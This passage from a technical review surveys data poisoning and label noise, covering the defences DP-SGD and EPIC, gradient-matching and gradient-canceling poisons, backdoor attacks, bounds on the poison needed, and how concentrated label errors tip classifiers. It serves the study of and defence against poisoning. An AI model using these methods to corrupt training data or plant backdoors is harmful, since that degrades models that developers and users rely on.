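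Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested this in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020), after observing that poisoned examples tend to have longer gradients than clean ones. They used DP-SGD, a training method from differential privacy that limits the length of each example's gradient (clipping) and then adds random noise. They trained logistic regression to tell dresses from coats, using 10,800 small images. When they added examples with randomly flipped labels, equal in number to 40% of the clean data, the model lost 2.8% of its original accuracy without clipping and 1.1% with the best clipping limit. Adding noise did not help further.

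Clipping failed against a stronger attack with optimized poisons. The model lost 17.8% of its accuracy without clipping and 21.7% with a tight clipping limit. Clipping limits the size of each gradient, but many clipped gradients in the same direction still add up. Hong and colleagues ran both tests on a model too small to memorize isolated points, so the results are weak evidence about whether clipping improves on memorization in a deep network.

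On deep networks, the loss of accuracy from DP-SGD is easier to see than the benefit. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022), DP-SGD reduced the success rate of a targeted attack on CIFAR-10 from 45% to 2%, but overall accuracy fell from 94.95% to 80.71%. Some of that loss probably comes from the random noise rather than the cap, but the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

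A different penalty leads to a similar trade-off. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, penalized networks for a loss that changes quickly with the input. He proved for kernel regression that a stronger penalty always leaves more of the training data unfitted. In a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the penalty weakened backdoor poisons but also lowered test accuracy. Training for five times as many epochs raised training accuracy again but also made the poison more effective.

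### When suppressing memorization costs more than it saves

All these methods also make it harder to memorize rare, correctly labeled examples. In Feldman's calculations, limiting memorization lowered accuracy by at least 1.5 percentage points.

If fitting random flips raises error by about as many percentage points as the noise rate, as the slope of one implies, then a method that prevents memorization but raises error by 1.5 points helps only when more than about 1.5% of the labels are wrong. At the 20% noise rate in Wen and colleagues' experiment, leaving the wrong labels unfitted is clearly better. Against an attacker who can flip only 1% of labels at random, it may be better to fit everything. This comparison is rough because the 1.5 points come from a stylized model. The real threshold could be quite different, and it should vary with how many rare examples the data contain.

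### Dropping suspected poisons during training

A developer who could find the poisoned points could drop only those and keep the rare clean examples. For random label flips, an obvious filter is to drop the examples that the network fits worst early in training. This would also remove some rare clean examples, but most flipped examples in crowded subpopulations should stand out.

Yang and colleagues found that this filter works poorly against targeted attacks. In their main attack, gradient matching, the attacker alters 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, changing each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels and leaving the labels correct. Training on the altered images moves the network's parameters in nearly the same direction as training on the target image with the attacker's chosen label would. Since their labels are correct, the poisoned images need not have an unusually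 high loss. Dropping the examples with the highest loss or the lowest confidence removed many clean images and missed many of the effective poisons.

Yang and colleagues searched for the smallest group of poisons that could make the attack succeed on its own. When they trained a network from scratch, this group contained only about 8% of the 500 poisons, or 40 images. When they retrained only the last layer of a pretrained network, it contained about 90%. Their explanation is that small alterations to an image can rarely make its gradient resemble the target's across a whole network, but can often do so for a single layer.

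The effective poisons did stand out in another way. Each started as a different image and came to imitate the target along its own path, so its gradient soon resembled neither the gradients of its own class nor those of the other effective poisons. Yang and colleagues built a defense on this, called EPIC:

1. Train normally for 10 to 30 epochs.
2. In each class, choose a set of representative examples, so that every example's gradient is close to that of some representative.
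3. Match every example to its closest representative, and drop each representative that no other example matches.
4. Continue training on what is left, and repeat the selection every few epochs.

The table shows their results against gradient matching after 200 epochs. Success means that the network gave the target image the attacker's label.

| Defense | Attack success | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
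| None | 45% | 94.95% |
| EPIC, 10% of examples as representatives | 2.3% | 92.50% |
| EPIC, 20% | 1.0% | 89.71% |
| EPIC, 30% | 0.7% | 87.05% |
| DP-SGD | 2% | 80.71% |

EPIC reduces accuracy far less than DP-SGD does, but it still lowers it by between 2.5 and 8 points to protect against an attack that leaves ordinary accuracy almost unchanged. The clean images it drops are those whose gradients resemble no others, and many of them are presumably the rare examples that a network should keep, according to Feldman's theory. That link to rare examples is a guess, because Yang and colleagues report only overall accuracy.

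EPIC no longer reduced accuracy when only the last layer was retrained. Against an attack called Bullseye Polytope, it cut the success rate from 86% to 1%, and accuracy rose slightly, from 94.69% to 94.80%. This is consistent with Feldman and Zhang's finding that very little memorization happens in the last layer when the layers below it are frozen, so dropping unusual examples does little harm.

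The attacker designed all of these poisons to act on the same target, so they are coordinated even though their gradients are far apart. An attacker who knew about EPIC could try to make the poisons' gradients similar, so that EPIC would group them together and not remove them. Yang and colleagues expect this to require a lot of computation and possibly be less effective, but they did not test it. Sleeper Agent, a backdoor attack, still succeeded 11.55% of the time against EPIC, down from 78.54% without it.

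Shorter training may also have protected their undefended networks. The gradient matching attack succeeded 25% of the time after 40 epochs and 45% after 200. But the longer run also raised ordinary accuracy from 92.48% to 94.95% and used a different schedule of step sizes, so the difference in attack success may not be due to training length alone.

### Errors close to memorized points

Fitting wrong labels can create errors close to many correctly classified inputs, even when it hardly affects average accuracy. Belkin and colleagues proved this for their weighted vote. Random testing rarely finds these errors, but a deliberate search can find them easily.

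A one-dimensional example shows how both can be true. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a classifier fits 10,000 training points, including 100 at random places with wrong labels. If each wrong label affects an interval one millionth wide, clean test error is 0.01%. But someone who can shift inputs by up to 0.005 in either direction can move any input within a stretch about 0.01 wide onto a given wrong label. The 100 stretches together cover about 63% of the line, so about 63% of inputs can be shifted into an error. With ten times as much data and the same noise rate, practically all of them can.

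Extra dimensions make wrong labels much harder to reach. In a square, with shifts of up to 0.005 in each direction, only about 1% of inputs can reach any of the same 100 wrong labels. In ten dimensions, the share is about one in 10^18.

In *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, Paleka and Sanyal turn this reasoning into a lower bound for any interpolating classifier. Let ρ be the size of the changes an attacker can make to an input, and N the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover all possible inputs. Any two points in the same ball are at most ρ apart, so one wrong label puts every correctly classified input of its class in that ball within the attacker's reach. The balls that contain most of the data each receive such a label once the training set is large enough. The theorem states that if there are at least

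(8N/η) × log(2N/δ)

training examples, where η is the noise rate, then with probability 1 − δ an attacker can cause an error on at least a quarter of all inputs.

The number of examples the theorem requires, N, grows exponentially with dimension, so the theorem rarely applies to real data. For MNIST with ρ = 0.2, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that it would require about 10^784 examples. They also show that no general proof can do much better, because on a sphere in d dimensions, some classifier can fit 1.01^d noisy examples and still resist small changes to nearly every input.

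Networks trained on only 50,000 MNIST images nevertheless become much more fragile after fitting noisy labels. Arpit and colleagues had seen the same shift as their networks began to fit noise. If interpolation alone doesn't force this fragility, it must depend on how networks interpolate. Paleka and Sanyal illustrate one possibility with T-shaped regions where a model predicts the wrong label. Ordinary inputs lie along a line, and the stem of the T meets that line in a tiny interval around the mislabeled point, so ordinary test inputs almost never fall in it. The wide bar of the T lies just off the line, so small changes can move many ordinary inputs into it.

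When a classifier fits every training label, an attacker gains surprisingly little from choosing where to put the wrong ones. Paleka and Sanyal compare the worst possible placement with random flips by the share of inputs each leaves vulnerable to adversarial changes, even in the most robust classifier that fits the data. Random flips leave at least half as large a share vulnerable, provided that the input changes can be twice as large and the training set is larger by a logarithmic factor. The result assumes that the attacker's placement makes a substantial share of inputs vulnerable.

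Wrong labels do less harm of this kind if they fall only on rare inputs. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks on a version of CIFAR-10 in which human annotators had mislabeled about 9% of the images. These networks resisted small input changes almost as well as networks trained on the original labels, while random errors at the same rate made networks clearly more fragile. The images people mislabeled had higher memorization scores than average, so the human errors probably fell mostly on unusual images, far from most test inputs.

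More recent work finds the same split between average and worst-case error when the task is to predict a number. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (Peng and Yang, 2026) compares the best possible interpolating method with the best possible method of any kind when an attacker can move each input by up to a distance r. Without an attacker, the error of both methods shrinks equally fast as the amount of data grows. With an attacker, interpolation adds a term to the error that depends on the largest label noise among the training points within distance r of the input.

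With n training points in d dimensions, the number within reach is roughly proportional to n × r^d. The added error is small while this number is far below one, but once the number is large, the error grows with its logarithm, because more data give the attacker more noisy points to choose from. Peng and Yang call this a "curse of sample size". They prove that a method can avoid it if it misses the training labels by a margin that grows like the square root of log n, which leaves nearly all the noise unfitted.

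Their simulations show the curse in one dimension. When the training set grew from 80 to 300 points and the attacker could shift inputs by 0.1, the error of an ordinary smoothing method fell from 0.191 to 0.121, while that of an interpolating method rose from 1.233 to 2.246. The interpolating method uses sharply peaked weights, much like Belkin and colleagues' vote, and is among those recommended in theory for ordinary inputs.

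Peng and Yang also trained a neural network to predict the fuel economy of cars from their weight and horsepower, using 300 cars for training and 92 for testing. Between epochs 30 and 1,000, as the network fitted its training data more closely, its ordinary error rose by 14% and its error under attack more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042. The attacker could change each feature by a tenth of its range, which is more than the imperceptible changes in most work on images. When the network used all seven features, the error under attack grew less relative to the ordinary error, as expected from the dependence on dimension.

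The best time to stop training also depended on the type of error. With two features, ordinary error was lowest at epoch 30 and error under attack was lowest at epoch 20, so a developer who chooses the stopping point by ordinary test error may train too long to get the most robust network.

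## Accuracy lost to poisoning attacks on neural networks

Most of the wrong labels discussed so far were random, but an attacker can choose the labels and also design the inputs. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) compared several such attacks under the same conditions. Each attack added poisoned points equal to 3% of the clean training set, or 1,260 images for MNIST and 1,050 for CIFAR-10. The researchers then retrained the model from scratch on the clean and poisoned data together and measured the drop in test accuracy.

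The simplest attack added images with flipped labels. In the strongest attack, a second network generated all the poisoned images together. The attacker adjusted that network so that a classifier trained on the clean and poisoned images would do as badly as possible on held-out images. The table gives accuracy losses in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy without poison | Lost to label flips | Lost to best earlier attack | Lost to jointly optimized poisons |
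|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.79 | 2.79 |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 98.04% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 1.50 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.13% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1.11 |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 69.44% | 0.45 | 1.13 | 4.29 |
| ResNet-18 (18 layers), CIFAR-10 | 94.95% | 0.16 | 2.05 | 5.54 |

The label flips reduced logistic regression's accuracy but barely affected the networks', as the buffer argument predicts. The ranking of the two MNIST networks means little, because 0.01 points is one test image out of 10,000. One of the earlier attacks raised the convolutional network's accuracy by 0.42 points.

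Whether the networks memorized the flipped labels is less clear. Lu and colleagues started their optimized poisons from copies of training images. If they made the flipped points in the same way, each flipped image also appeared in the training set with its correct label, and no network can fit both. That would help explain why ResNet-18 lost only 0.16 points of accuracy. At the slope of one that Mallinar and colleagues observed in networks that had fitted every wrong label, it would have lost nearly 3.

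In a further test, they added as many images with flipped labels as there were clean images, and the two MNIST networks lost only 0.10 and 0.07 points of accuracy. Their usual rule changed the label y to 10 − y, so every 3 became a 7. With equal numbers of flipped and clean images, that rule would label 3s as "7" as often as "3", and accuracy on most digits should have collapsed. The small losses are easier to explain if the wrong labels varied in this test, leaving the correct label as the most common one for each digit, as in the experiments by Rolnick and colleagues.

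### Designed poisons and network size

The results for optimized poisons fit less well with the claim that large networks resist poisoning. ResNet-18 lost more accuracy than the small CIFAR-10 network, so size alone did not protect it. Its error rate more than doubled, from 5.05% to 10.59%, while the small network's rose by about a seventh.

In that comparison, each model was attacked with poisons made for it. Lu and colleagues also tried the same poisons on all three MNIST models, which is a fairer test of the models. Poisons made for the convolutional network lowered accuracy by 3.22 percentage points for logistic regression, 1.47 for the three-layer network and 1.11 for the convolutional network. Poisons made for logistic regression lowered the two networks' accuracy by only 0.12 and 0.27 points. Both results favor the networks, at least in percentage points, and the second suggests that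 attacks are harder when the attacker doesn't know which model the developer will use.

The optimized poisons also kept their correct labels, so a network had no wrong label to store as an exception. When Lu and colleagues removed the 3% of training points with the highest loss, the accuracy lost to poisoning fell only from 1.50 to 1.49 points for the three-layer network and from 1.11 to 1.10 for the convolutional one. The poisons were apparently no harder to fit than clean images. They must have reduced accuracy by changing what the network learned about other images, and memorizing outliers does not protect against that.

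*The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) gives a reason why designed poisons might become more effective as models grow while label flips do not. In a model with many parameters, the gradients of honest examples point in nearly unrelated directions, so each one gives little information about where the parameters should go. An attacker who controls the inputs can make every poison push the same way. In linear and logistic regression with D parameters, a designed poison can therefore be up to about √D times as influential as an honest example, an advantage that flipping labels alone does not give. Hoang extends the argument to neural networks only informally and expects it to hold less strongly there.

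### How much of the resilience came from weak attacks

Earlier attacks on neural networks may have failed simply because the attacks were poor. Many design poisoned points one at a time, which takes far too long for a large model. The back-gradient attack from the 2017 digit experiment took 2,153 hours against the MNIST convolutional network and lowered its accuracy by 0.09 points.

Another earlier attack, called min-max, searches for points that are as hard as possible for the model to fit. It lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 2.55 percentage points but did not lower the networks' accuracy. Memorization could explain this, since a point stops being difficult once the network has fitted it. But Lu and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that a point's effect on training loss is a weak predictor of its effect on test accuracy.

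A year later, *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) introduced a stronger attack called gradient canceling. The attacker first alters a trained model's parameters directly to make it inaccurate, then designs poisons whose gradients cancel those of the clean data at these parameters, so that training would tend to settle there. The table shows the points of accuracy lost with 3% added poison.

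| Model | 2022 attack | Gradient canceling | Gradient canceling, valid pixel values only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 2.79 | 22.97 | 11.28 |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 1.50 | 6.10 | 3.25 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 1.11 | 9.55 | 5.87 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 5.54 | 13.73 | not given |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 4.42 | 13.22 | not given |

A good part of the resilience in the 2022 results was therefore due to weak attacks. The last column is more realistic than the unrestricted attack, which can use pixel values that no image file could contain. Even in that column, every model lost more percentage points of accuracy than the percentage of poison added.

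Logistic regression still lost the most accuracy, but the comparison is uneven because its target model was about 71 points less accurate than the clean one, compared with 20 to 25 points for the networks' targets. The larger network was easier to poison when damage is measured as a share of the intended loss. With 3% poison and no limits on pixel values, the attack achieved 32% of that loss on logistic regression, 39% on the MNIST convolutional network and 63% on ResNet-18.

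*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) tests an attacker with much more access, who sees the network's parameters at every training step and adds newly designed images to each batch. When these images made up 1% of each batch, training broke down in three of four runs of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and the attack could reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. The attack failed against Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales each step, where the best validation accuracy fell only from 67.1% to 66.3%.

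This is a worst case that few real attackers could arrange. The poisoned images also change at every step, so the network never gets a fixed set to memorize. The result shows that 1% poison can ruin a network despite its spare capacity, but it provides little evidence about poison that someone plants in a dataset before training.

### The least poison that can produce a given bad model

Lu and colleagues also proved that an attacker cannot produce some bad models without adding enough poison, however cleverly the poison is designed. The proof is easiest to follow for logistic regression with two classes, labeled +1 and −1.

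Training settles where the gradients of all the examples average to zero. Suppose the attacker wants it to settle at a bad weight vector w. Let t be the score that w gives an example, multiplied by the example's label, so that t is negative when the model misclassifies it. The dot product of w with the example's gradient is

−t / (1 + e^t).

For misclassified examples this is positive, and it has no upper limit. A bad model misclassifies many clean examples, so their average is usually positive and the poisons have to supply negative values to cancel it. But the expression never falls below about −0.28, which it reaches at t ≈ 1.28. A useful poison must agree with the bad model, and a point that agrees with it very strongly hardly affects training at all. The attacker therefore needs at least

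(average over the clean examples) / 0.28

poisoned points per clean example. If the clean average is 0.14, that means one poisoned point for every two clean ones.

For networks, a similar condition on the last layer is necessary but may not be sufficient. Lu and colleagues used the two-class formula as a rough guide for the models in the table above, although the provable minimum for ten classes is about four times smaller. For the MNIST convolutional network, the formula gave 0.98 poisoned examples per clean one to reach a model that was 24.78 percentage points less accurate. With that much poison, the attack lowered accuracy by 23.77 percentage points.

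This minimum amount of poison helps explain why small amounts rarely ruin a classifier completely. It comes from the shape of the loss function and applies to logistic regression too, so it doesn't depend on spare capacity. However, the minimum applies only to producing one particular model, and less poison can still do a lot of damage. The same convolutional network lost 9.55 points of accuracy with about a thirtieth of the required amount.

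Attacks that alter existing training data instead of adding to it seem to need even more poisoned data. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) reports that they usually have to change the entire training set to remain effective.

The size of the training set also matters. Lu and colleagues tested two older attacks on the task of telling 1s from 7s, and both became weaker as the training set grew with the poison kept at 3%. Spare capacity can't explain this, because a model of fixed size has less of it when there are more examples to fit. Results from the 1,000-image training sets of 2017 may therefore overstate the damage the same attacks would do with a full dataset.

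### Linear models that resist poisoning

Some linear models also resist poisoning, and they can't do so by storing exceptions. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran the best available attacks on linear classifiers for seven two-class datasets, again with 3% poison. For support vector machines, which fit a flat boundary with a wide gap around it, the attacks raised the error rate by only 2.7 percentage points at telling 6s from 9s, but by 31.9 points on Enron, a collection of emails labeled as spam or not.

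Two properties of the data accounted for much of this difference. The first is the distance between the classes relative to their spread, measured along the direction that the clean classifier uses. This ratio was 6.92 for the 6s and 9s and 1.18 for Enron. The second is how far out the attacker may place a poisoned point. Pixel values have fixed limits, and the distance between the two digit classes was 24% of the width of the permitted region. For Enron it was 1%, so a single poisoned point could lie very far from the genuine emails.

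Suya and colleagues proved a bound that shows why both properties matter. If the attacker adds ε poisoned points per clean one, then

error after poisoning ≤ average loss of the clean model + ε × largest possible loss on a poisoned point,

where the last term is a cap that grows with the width of the permitted region. Training chooses the model with the lowest total loss, and the clean model is always one of the candidates. If the poisons can't make the clean model look bad, training has no reason to move to a much worse one. Suppose the clean model has an average loss of 0.02 and a poisoned point can have a loss of at most 4. With 3% poison, the error can't exceed 0.02 + 0.03 × 4, or 14%. If the largest loss is 40, the bound is above 100% and guarantees nothing.

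This suggests another explanation for the resilience of deep networks. Their last layer is a linear classifier, and the layers below it learn features that separate the classes. Suya and colleagues tested part of this idea by training linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships, using features from networks at different stages of training. Better features separated the classes more and made poisoning less damaging, with a correlation of −0.98 between the separation and the increase in error from poisoning.

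The evidence is correlational, and the networks that supplied the features had been trained on clean data. Poisoning the training of a whole network may also make its features worse. But if this explanation is right, a large network resists poisoning partly because it represents clean data well, and its ability to memorize outliers matters less than the buffer argument implies.

### Whether the networks memorized the poison

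None of these results directly shows what happened to the poisoned points. In both papers, Lu and colleagues judge attacks by test accuracy after retraining, which does not show whether a network memorized a flipped label or never fitted it. Wei and colleagues inferred the link between wrong-label poisoning and memorization from networks that fitted random labels, and did not measure it in a poisoned network. Becker and colleagues made the closest measurement described so far, but it covered only random errors.

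The missing experiment would not be especially difficult on a small dataset. Feldman and Zhang's method would give each poisoned point a memorization score and identify which test predictions change when the point is present. For label flips, this would distinguish local memorization from outvoting. For correctly labeled poisons, the scores might be very low, since a network could predict their labels without training on them.

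### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Newer work has mostly repeated the earlier findings without extending them to much larger image networks. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning with Data in the Wild*, Lu (2025) brings together the two studies above and again concludes that neural networks are much more robust than linear models. Lu adds that pretrained feature extractors become more vulnerable when the new task differs greatly from their training data. This fits the feature-based explanation, because features learned for one kind of image may not separate the classes in another.

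Khan and Abusaqer found the same pattern on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. On Fashion-MNIST, label flips lowered a random forest's accuracy by at most 0.7 points and did visibly more harm to two linear models. The effect of model size is inconsistent in tests on language models. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that larger models were more susceptible on average, while *PoisonBench* (2024) found that the trend differed between model families.

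Poisoning can also severely reduce accuracy on one class while barely changing average accuracy. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes a classifier of vehicle sounds whose training set contained about 3% trucks. Relabeling 48 truck recordings (0.5% of the training set) as cars made the classifier label 95.7% of trucks as cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Correctly labeled trucks still outnumbered the relabeled ones in the training set by about five to one.

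## Clustered and coordinated poisons

*Poisoned Acoustics* relabeled only a few recordings, but all of them sounded like trucks. When poisoned points share a feature, a network can fit them through that feature, and the wrong label then spreads to every input that has it. A linear classifier shows how this happens, and in the extreme case a single poisoned point is enough to cause it.

### A poisoned point with no features of its own

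In the earlier worked example, each input was a class mean, μ or −μ, plus random noise. The classifier could fit ten flipped labels with little harm because each flipped point had noise that no other point shared. Suppose an attacker instead adds one point exactly at μ, with no noise, and labels it −1.

A linear classifier through the origin, with weight vector w, fits this point only if w·μ is negative. A fresh input from the class at μ has the form μ + z, where z is its noise, and its score is

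w·μ + w·z.

The noise is as likely to lower the score as to raise it, so the score has the wrong sign at least half the time. The same is true of the other class by symmetry. Every linear classifier through the origin that fits the poisoned point therefore misclassifies at least half of all clean inputs, no matter how many clean examples it trained on. With 100,000 features and 10,000 clean examples, it could still fit every clean training label by using the noise in each example, so training accuracy would not reveal these errors.

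This does not contradict the theorem of Frei and colleagues, in which the adversary can change only labels. They also assume that the average squared length of the noise is at least a fixed fraction of the number of features, which makes an input with no noise practically impossible.

An intercept (a constant added to every score) confines the damage to one class. The classifier then misclassifies at least half of the inputs in the class at μ, or a quarter of all inputs if the classes are equally common. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (Kondo, 2025) extends the theory of harmless interpolation to classifiers with an intercept and finds that they sometimes need more dimensions.

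A small amount of private noise removes most of the harm. Let the poisoned point lie at μ + u, where u is at right angles to μ, and let the noise in clean inputs be normal with variance 1 in each feature. Among linear classifiers through the origin that fit the wrong label, the lowest possible clean test error is

Φ(−‖μ‖‖u‖ / √(‖μ‖² + ‖u‖²)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. For a class mean of length 10, as in the worked example, this gives:

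| Length of the poisoned point's private part | Lowest possible clean test error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 0.2% |

An ordinary input in that example has a private component of length 316. A harmless fit therefore exists even if the poisoned point's private component is only 1% as large, although training may not find it. The poisoned point's own features protect the model here, rather than the small number of poisoned points.

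The harm also depends on how long training lasts. After the first gradient step in the worked example, the clean examples push the score at μ about 10,000 toward the correct label, while the poisoned point pushes it only 100 the other way, so the classifier works well. w·μ turns negative only if training continues until the classifier fits every label.

### Several poisoned points in one direction

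Poisoned points that each have plenty of private noise can still do harm together. Suppose k of the 100 training points in the worked example come from one class and share an extra feature that no other training point has. The feature's squared length is 1,000, which is 1% of the squared length of each point's private noise. The attacker flips the labels of these k points.

After one gradient step, the average score of a fresh input from that class with the same feature, counted toward its correct label, is

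100 × (100 − 2k) − 1,000 × k.

The first term is the signal that the whole class shares, and the second is the combined effect of the flipped examples through their common feature. Chance overlaps add or subtract about 3,300.

| Flipped examples with the feature | Error on fresh inputs of that class with the feature | Error on inputs without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 11% | 0.3% |
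| 10 | 73% | 0.7% |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 3% |

If the feature is rare, average accuracy hardly changes. The flipped examples also look almost unrelated when compared in pairs, because the noise in any two has a correlation of only about 0.01. In the original example, an input needed a correlation of about 0.08 with a flipped point to take on its label. When ten flipped points share a direction, a correlation of 0.008 with each is enough.

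Correctly labeled examples with the feature would counteract the attack. If there are m of them, the second term becomes 1,000 × (m − k), so the feature does no harm when at least half of the examples that have it are correctly labeled.

A nonlinear network could also fit the point at μ by changing its prediction only in a small region around it. Ordinary inputs lie about 316 units from μ, so even a region with a radius of 100 would contain practically none of them. The network could fit the flipped examples that share a feature by changing its prediction only when that feature appears together with the private noise of one of those examples.

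But nothing in particular favors that second solution during training. The gradients from the flipped examples add up along the shared feature, just as the gradients from real cat examples add up along the features that cats share, so the network should learn the shared feature before the details unique to each example.

A flexible network may even make the attack easier. Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *Fragile Giants*, relabeled two thirds of a small cluster of points in a plane. A logistic regression's boundary hardly moved, because correctly labeled clusters nearby held it in place. A two-layer network with 300 units bent its boundary around the poisoned cluster and misclassified the whole cluster.

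### How much structured noise a classifier can outvote

Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, worked out when a wrong label becomes the most common one at a given input. They studied the best possible classifier for noisy data, which predicts the most common label at each input. It does not memorize wrong labels, and it overrides them where the correct label is more common.

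Suppose an input clearly belongs to one class, and a fraction ε of labels there are wrong, spread evenly over s other classes. The correct label keeps a share of 1 − ε, and each wrong one gets ε/s. The correct label stays ahead as long as

ε < s/(s + 1).

With uniform noise over c classes, s is c − 1, so the tipping point is (c − 1)/c, which is 90% for ten classes and 99.9% for a thousand. If every wrong label in a class goes to the same other class, s is 1 and the tipping point is 50%, however many classes there are.

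The tipping point can be lower still for ambiguous inputs. If an image has a 60% chance of being a cat and a 40% chance of being a dog, and only cats get wrong labels, then "dog" becomes the more common label once more than one cat in six is labeled a dog. Uniform noise does not have this effect, because it shrinks the differences between classes without changing their order. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) proves a similar robustness for networks whose estimates approach the true label probabilities as the amount of data grows, but leaves open whether it holds for other kinds of noise.

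Label noise that depends on the input can make wrong labels the majority in one region while the overall noise rate stays low. If 10% of all labels are wrong and an attacker concentrates them in regions where they form a bare majority, those regions can hold almost 20% of all inputs. The share of clear-cut inputs for which an attacker can make the wrong label the majority is at most about twice the noise rate. An attacker who controls 1% of the labels could do this to about 2% of inputs, which is a small share overall but could be every input from one group of users.

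With two classes, this can't happen if the chance of a wrong label at every input stays below a fixed bound that is less than one half. Theorists call this condition Massart noise. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) surveys this and other noise models, and treats poisoning separately because a poisoning attacker has more freedom.

Oyen and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic data, with up to ten classes in two dimensions and up to 50 in five. Under uniform and one-directional noise, a small network kept its accuracy until the noise rate neared the predicted tipping points, then lost it abruptly. For the worst regional noise, they mostly mislabeled points far from the true boundaries, giving each the next most likely class. This lowered accuracy significantly at noise rates of 10% and 20%. When they gave every point the same chance of being mislabeled,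 still with the next most likely class, the results matched those for class-based noise. The location of the errors therefore mattered more than the choice of wrong label.

These experiments provide little evidence about memorization. The network had two hidden layers of ten units, with about 250 parameters in total, and was trained on up to 1,000 two-dimensional points, so it probably could not have stored many exceptions. A larger network might confine some of the regional errors, or it might fit the poisoned regions more closely.

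They also tested four methods for training on noisy labels, using a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10. CleanLab removes examples whose labels look wrong. MixUp trains on blends of two examples and their labels. Symmetric cross-entropy is a loss designed to tolerate wrong labels. In Co-Teaching, two networks choose low-loss examples for each other. The table shows accuracy on clean test images when the mislabeled images from each class carry the label of one other class or the labels of five.

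| Method | 20% wrong, one class | 40% wrong, one class | 60% wrong, one class | 60% wrong, five classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleanLab | 88.4% | 83.4% | 21.7% | 81.7% |
| MixUp | 90.6% | 77.8% | 12.3% | 76.0% |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 86.2% | 57.4% | 15.5% | 63.5% |
| Co-Teaching | 87.2% | 67.8% | 22.8% | 50.2% |

The collapse between 40% and 60% fits the tipping point of 50%, and none of the methods moved it. That makes sense, because once most cats are labeled "dog", you can't tell from the labels which name is correct.

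The evidence on regional noise is weaker for real images. Oyen and colleagues made the chance of an error depend on how closely an image resembled other classes, which is not the worst case in their theory. At a noise rate of 20%, the four methods averaged 87.9% accuracy with this noise and 88.1% with one-directional class flips. At 40%, symmetric cross-entropy did much better with the image-dependent noise (74.7%) than with the class flips (57.4%).

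### Structured label errors in newer experiments

In most work from late 2025 and 2026, concentrated errors do more harm than scattered ones at the same rate. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) gave mislabeled CIFAR-10 images the label of the next class in the list. Accuracy in a condition called 100:100 was 40.72%, compared with 85.35% for random errors at the same level. If 100:100 means one wrong label for each correct one, the noise was exactly at the 50% tipping point, and a tied vote would produce about half the usual accuracy, as seen here.

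Concentrated errors also shrink a stronger model's advantage. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) compared a fine-tuned text classifier with logistic regression on word frequencies, using 2,818 training examples. When 20% of labels were wrong at random, the fine-tuned model lost 3.4 points of accuracy and logistic regression lost 6.9. When the wrong labels went to a single easily confused class, the losses were 7.4 and 10.1 points. The fine-tuned model's loss rose from about half of logistic regression's to about three quarters, although its figures come from single training runs.

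The extra harm probably comes more from concentrating the errors than from choosing similar classes. On MNIST, Rolnick and colleagues found that noise biased toward easily confused digits did slightly less damage than noise biased toward random ones.

In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) produced wrong labels by having image classifiers label blurred or otherwise degraded CIFAR-10 photographs. Severe degradation often made the classifiers give many different objects the same label. With strong pixel noise, the share of images labeled "frog" rose by 22 percentage points, and only 24% of the images with that label were frogs.

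Islam and colleagues then trained networks on the undegraded photographs with these labels. They compared the results with those from an older benchmark, whose errors came from weaker classifiers labeling clean images. At noise rates of about 11% and 19%, the two kinds of error had similar effects. At about 48% noise, Co-Teaching's accuracy was 65.8% on the older benchmark but only 43% to 45% with the new errors. The accuracy of plain training fell much less, from 63.3% to between 59% and 61%. Co-Teaching relies on wrong labels being harder to fit than correct ones, which stops being true when many wrong labels follow a common pattern. A defense that drops high-loss examples should fail against coordinated poisons for the same reason.

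Structured label errors do not always do more damage than random ones. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026) compared a medical vision-language model's labeling errors with random errors at the same rate. On two benchmarks, the model's errors lowered AUC (1 for perfect ranking, 0.5 for guessing) by 0.08 to 0.20 more than random errors did. On a third, which has 15 labels for each chest X-ray, they did slightly less damage.

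*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports another exception, for labels on an ordered scale. Shifting the ratings systematically did little harm because the model could adjust its thresholds, while random errors destroyed the order of the ratings. The harm seems to depend on whether the errors push the model toward a wrong answer on test inputs, and errors that follow a pattern the model can correct for do not.

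### Attacks on one subpopulation

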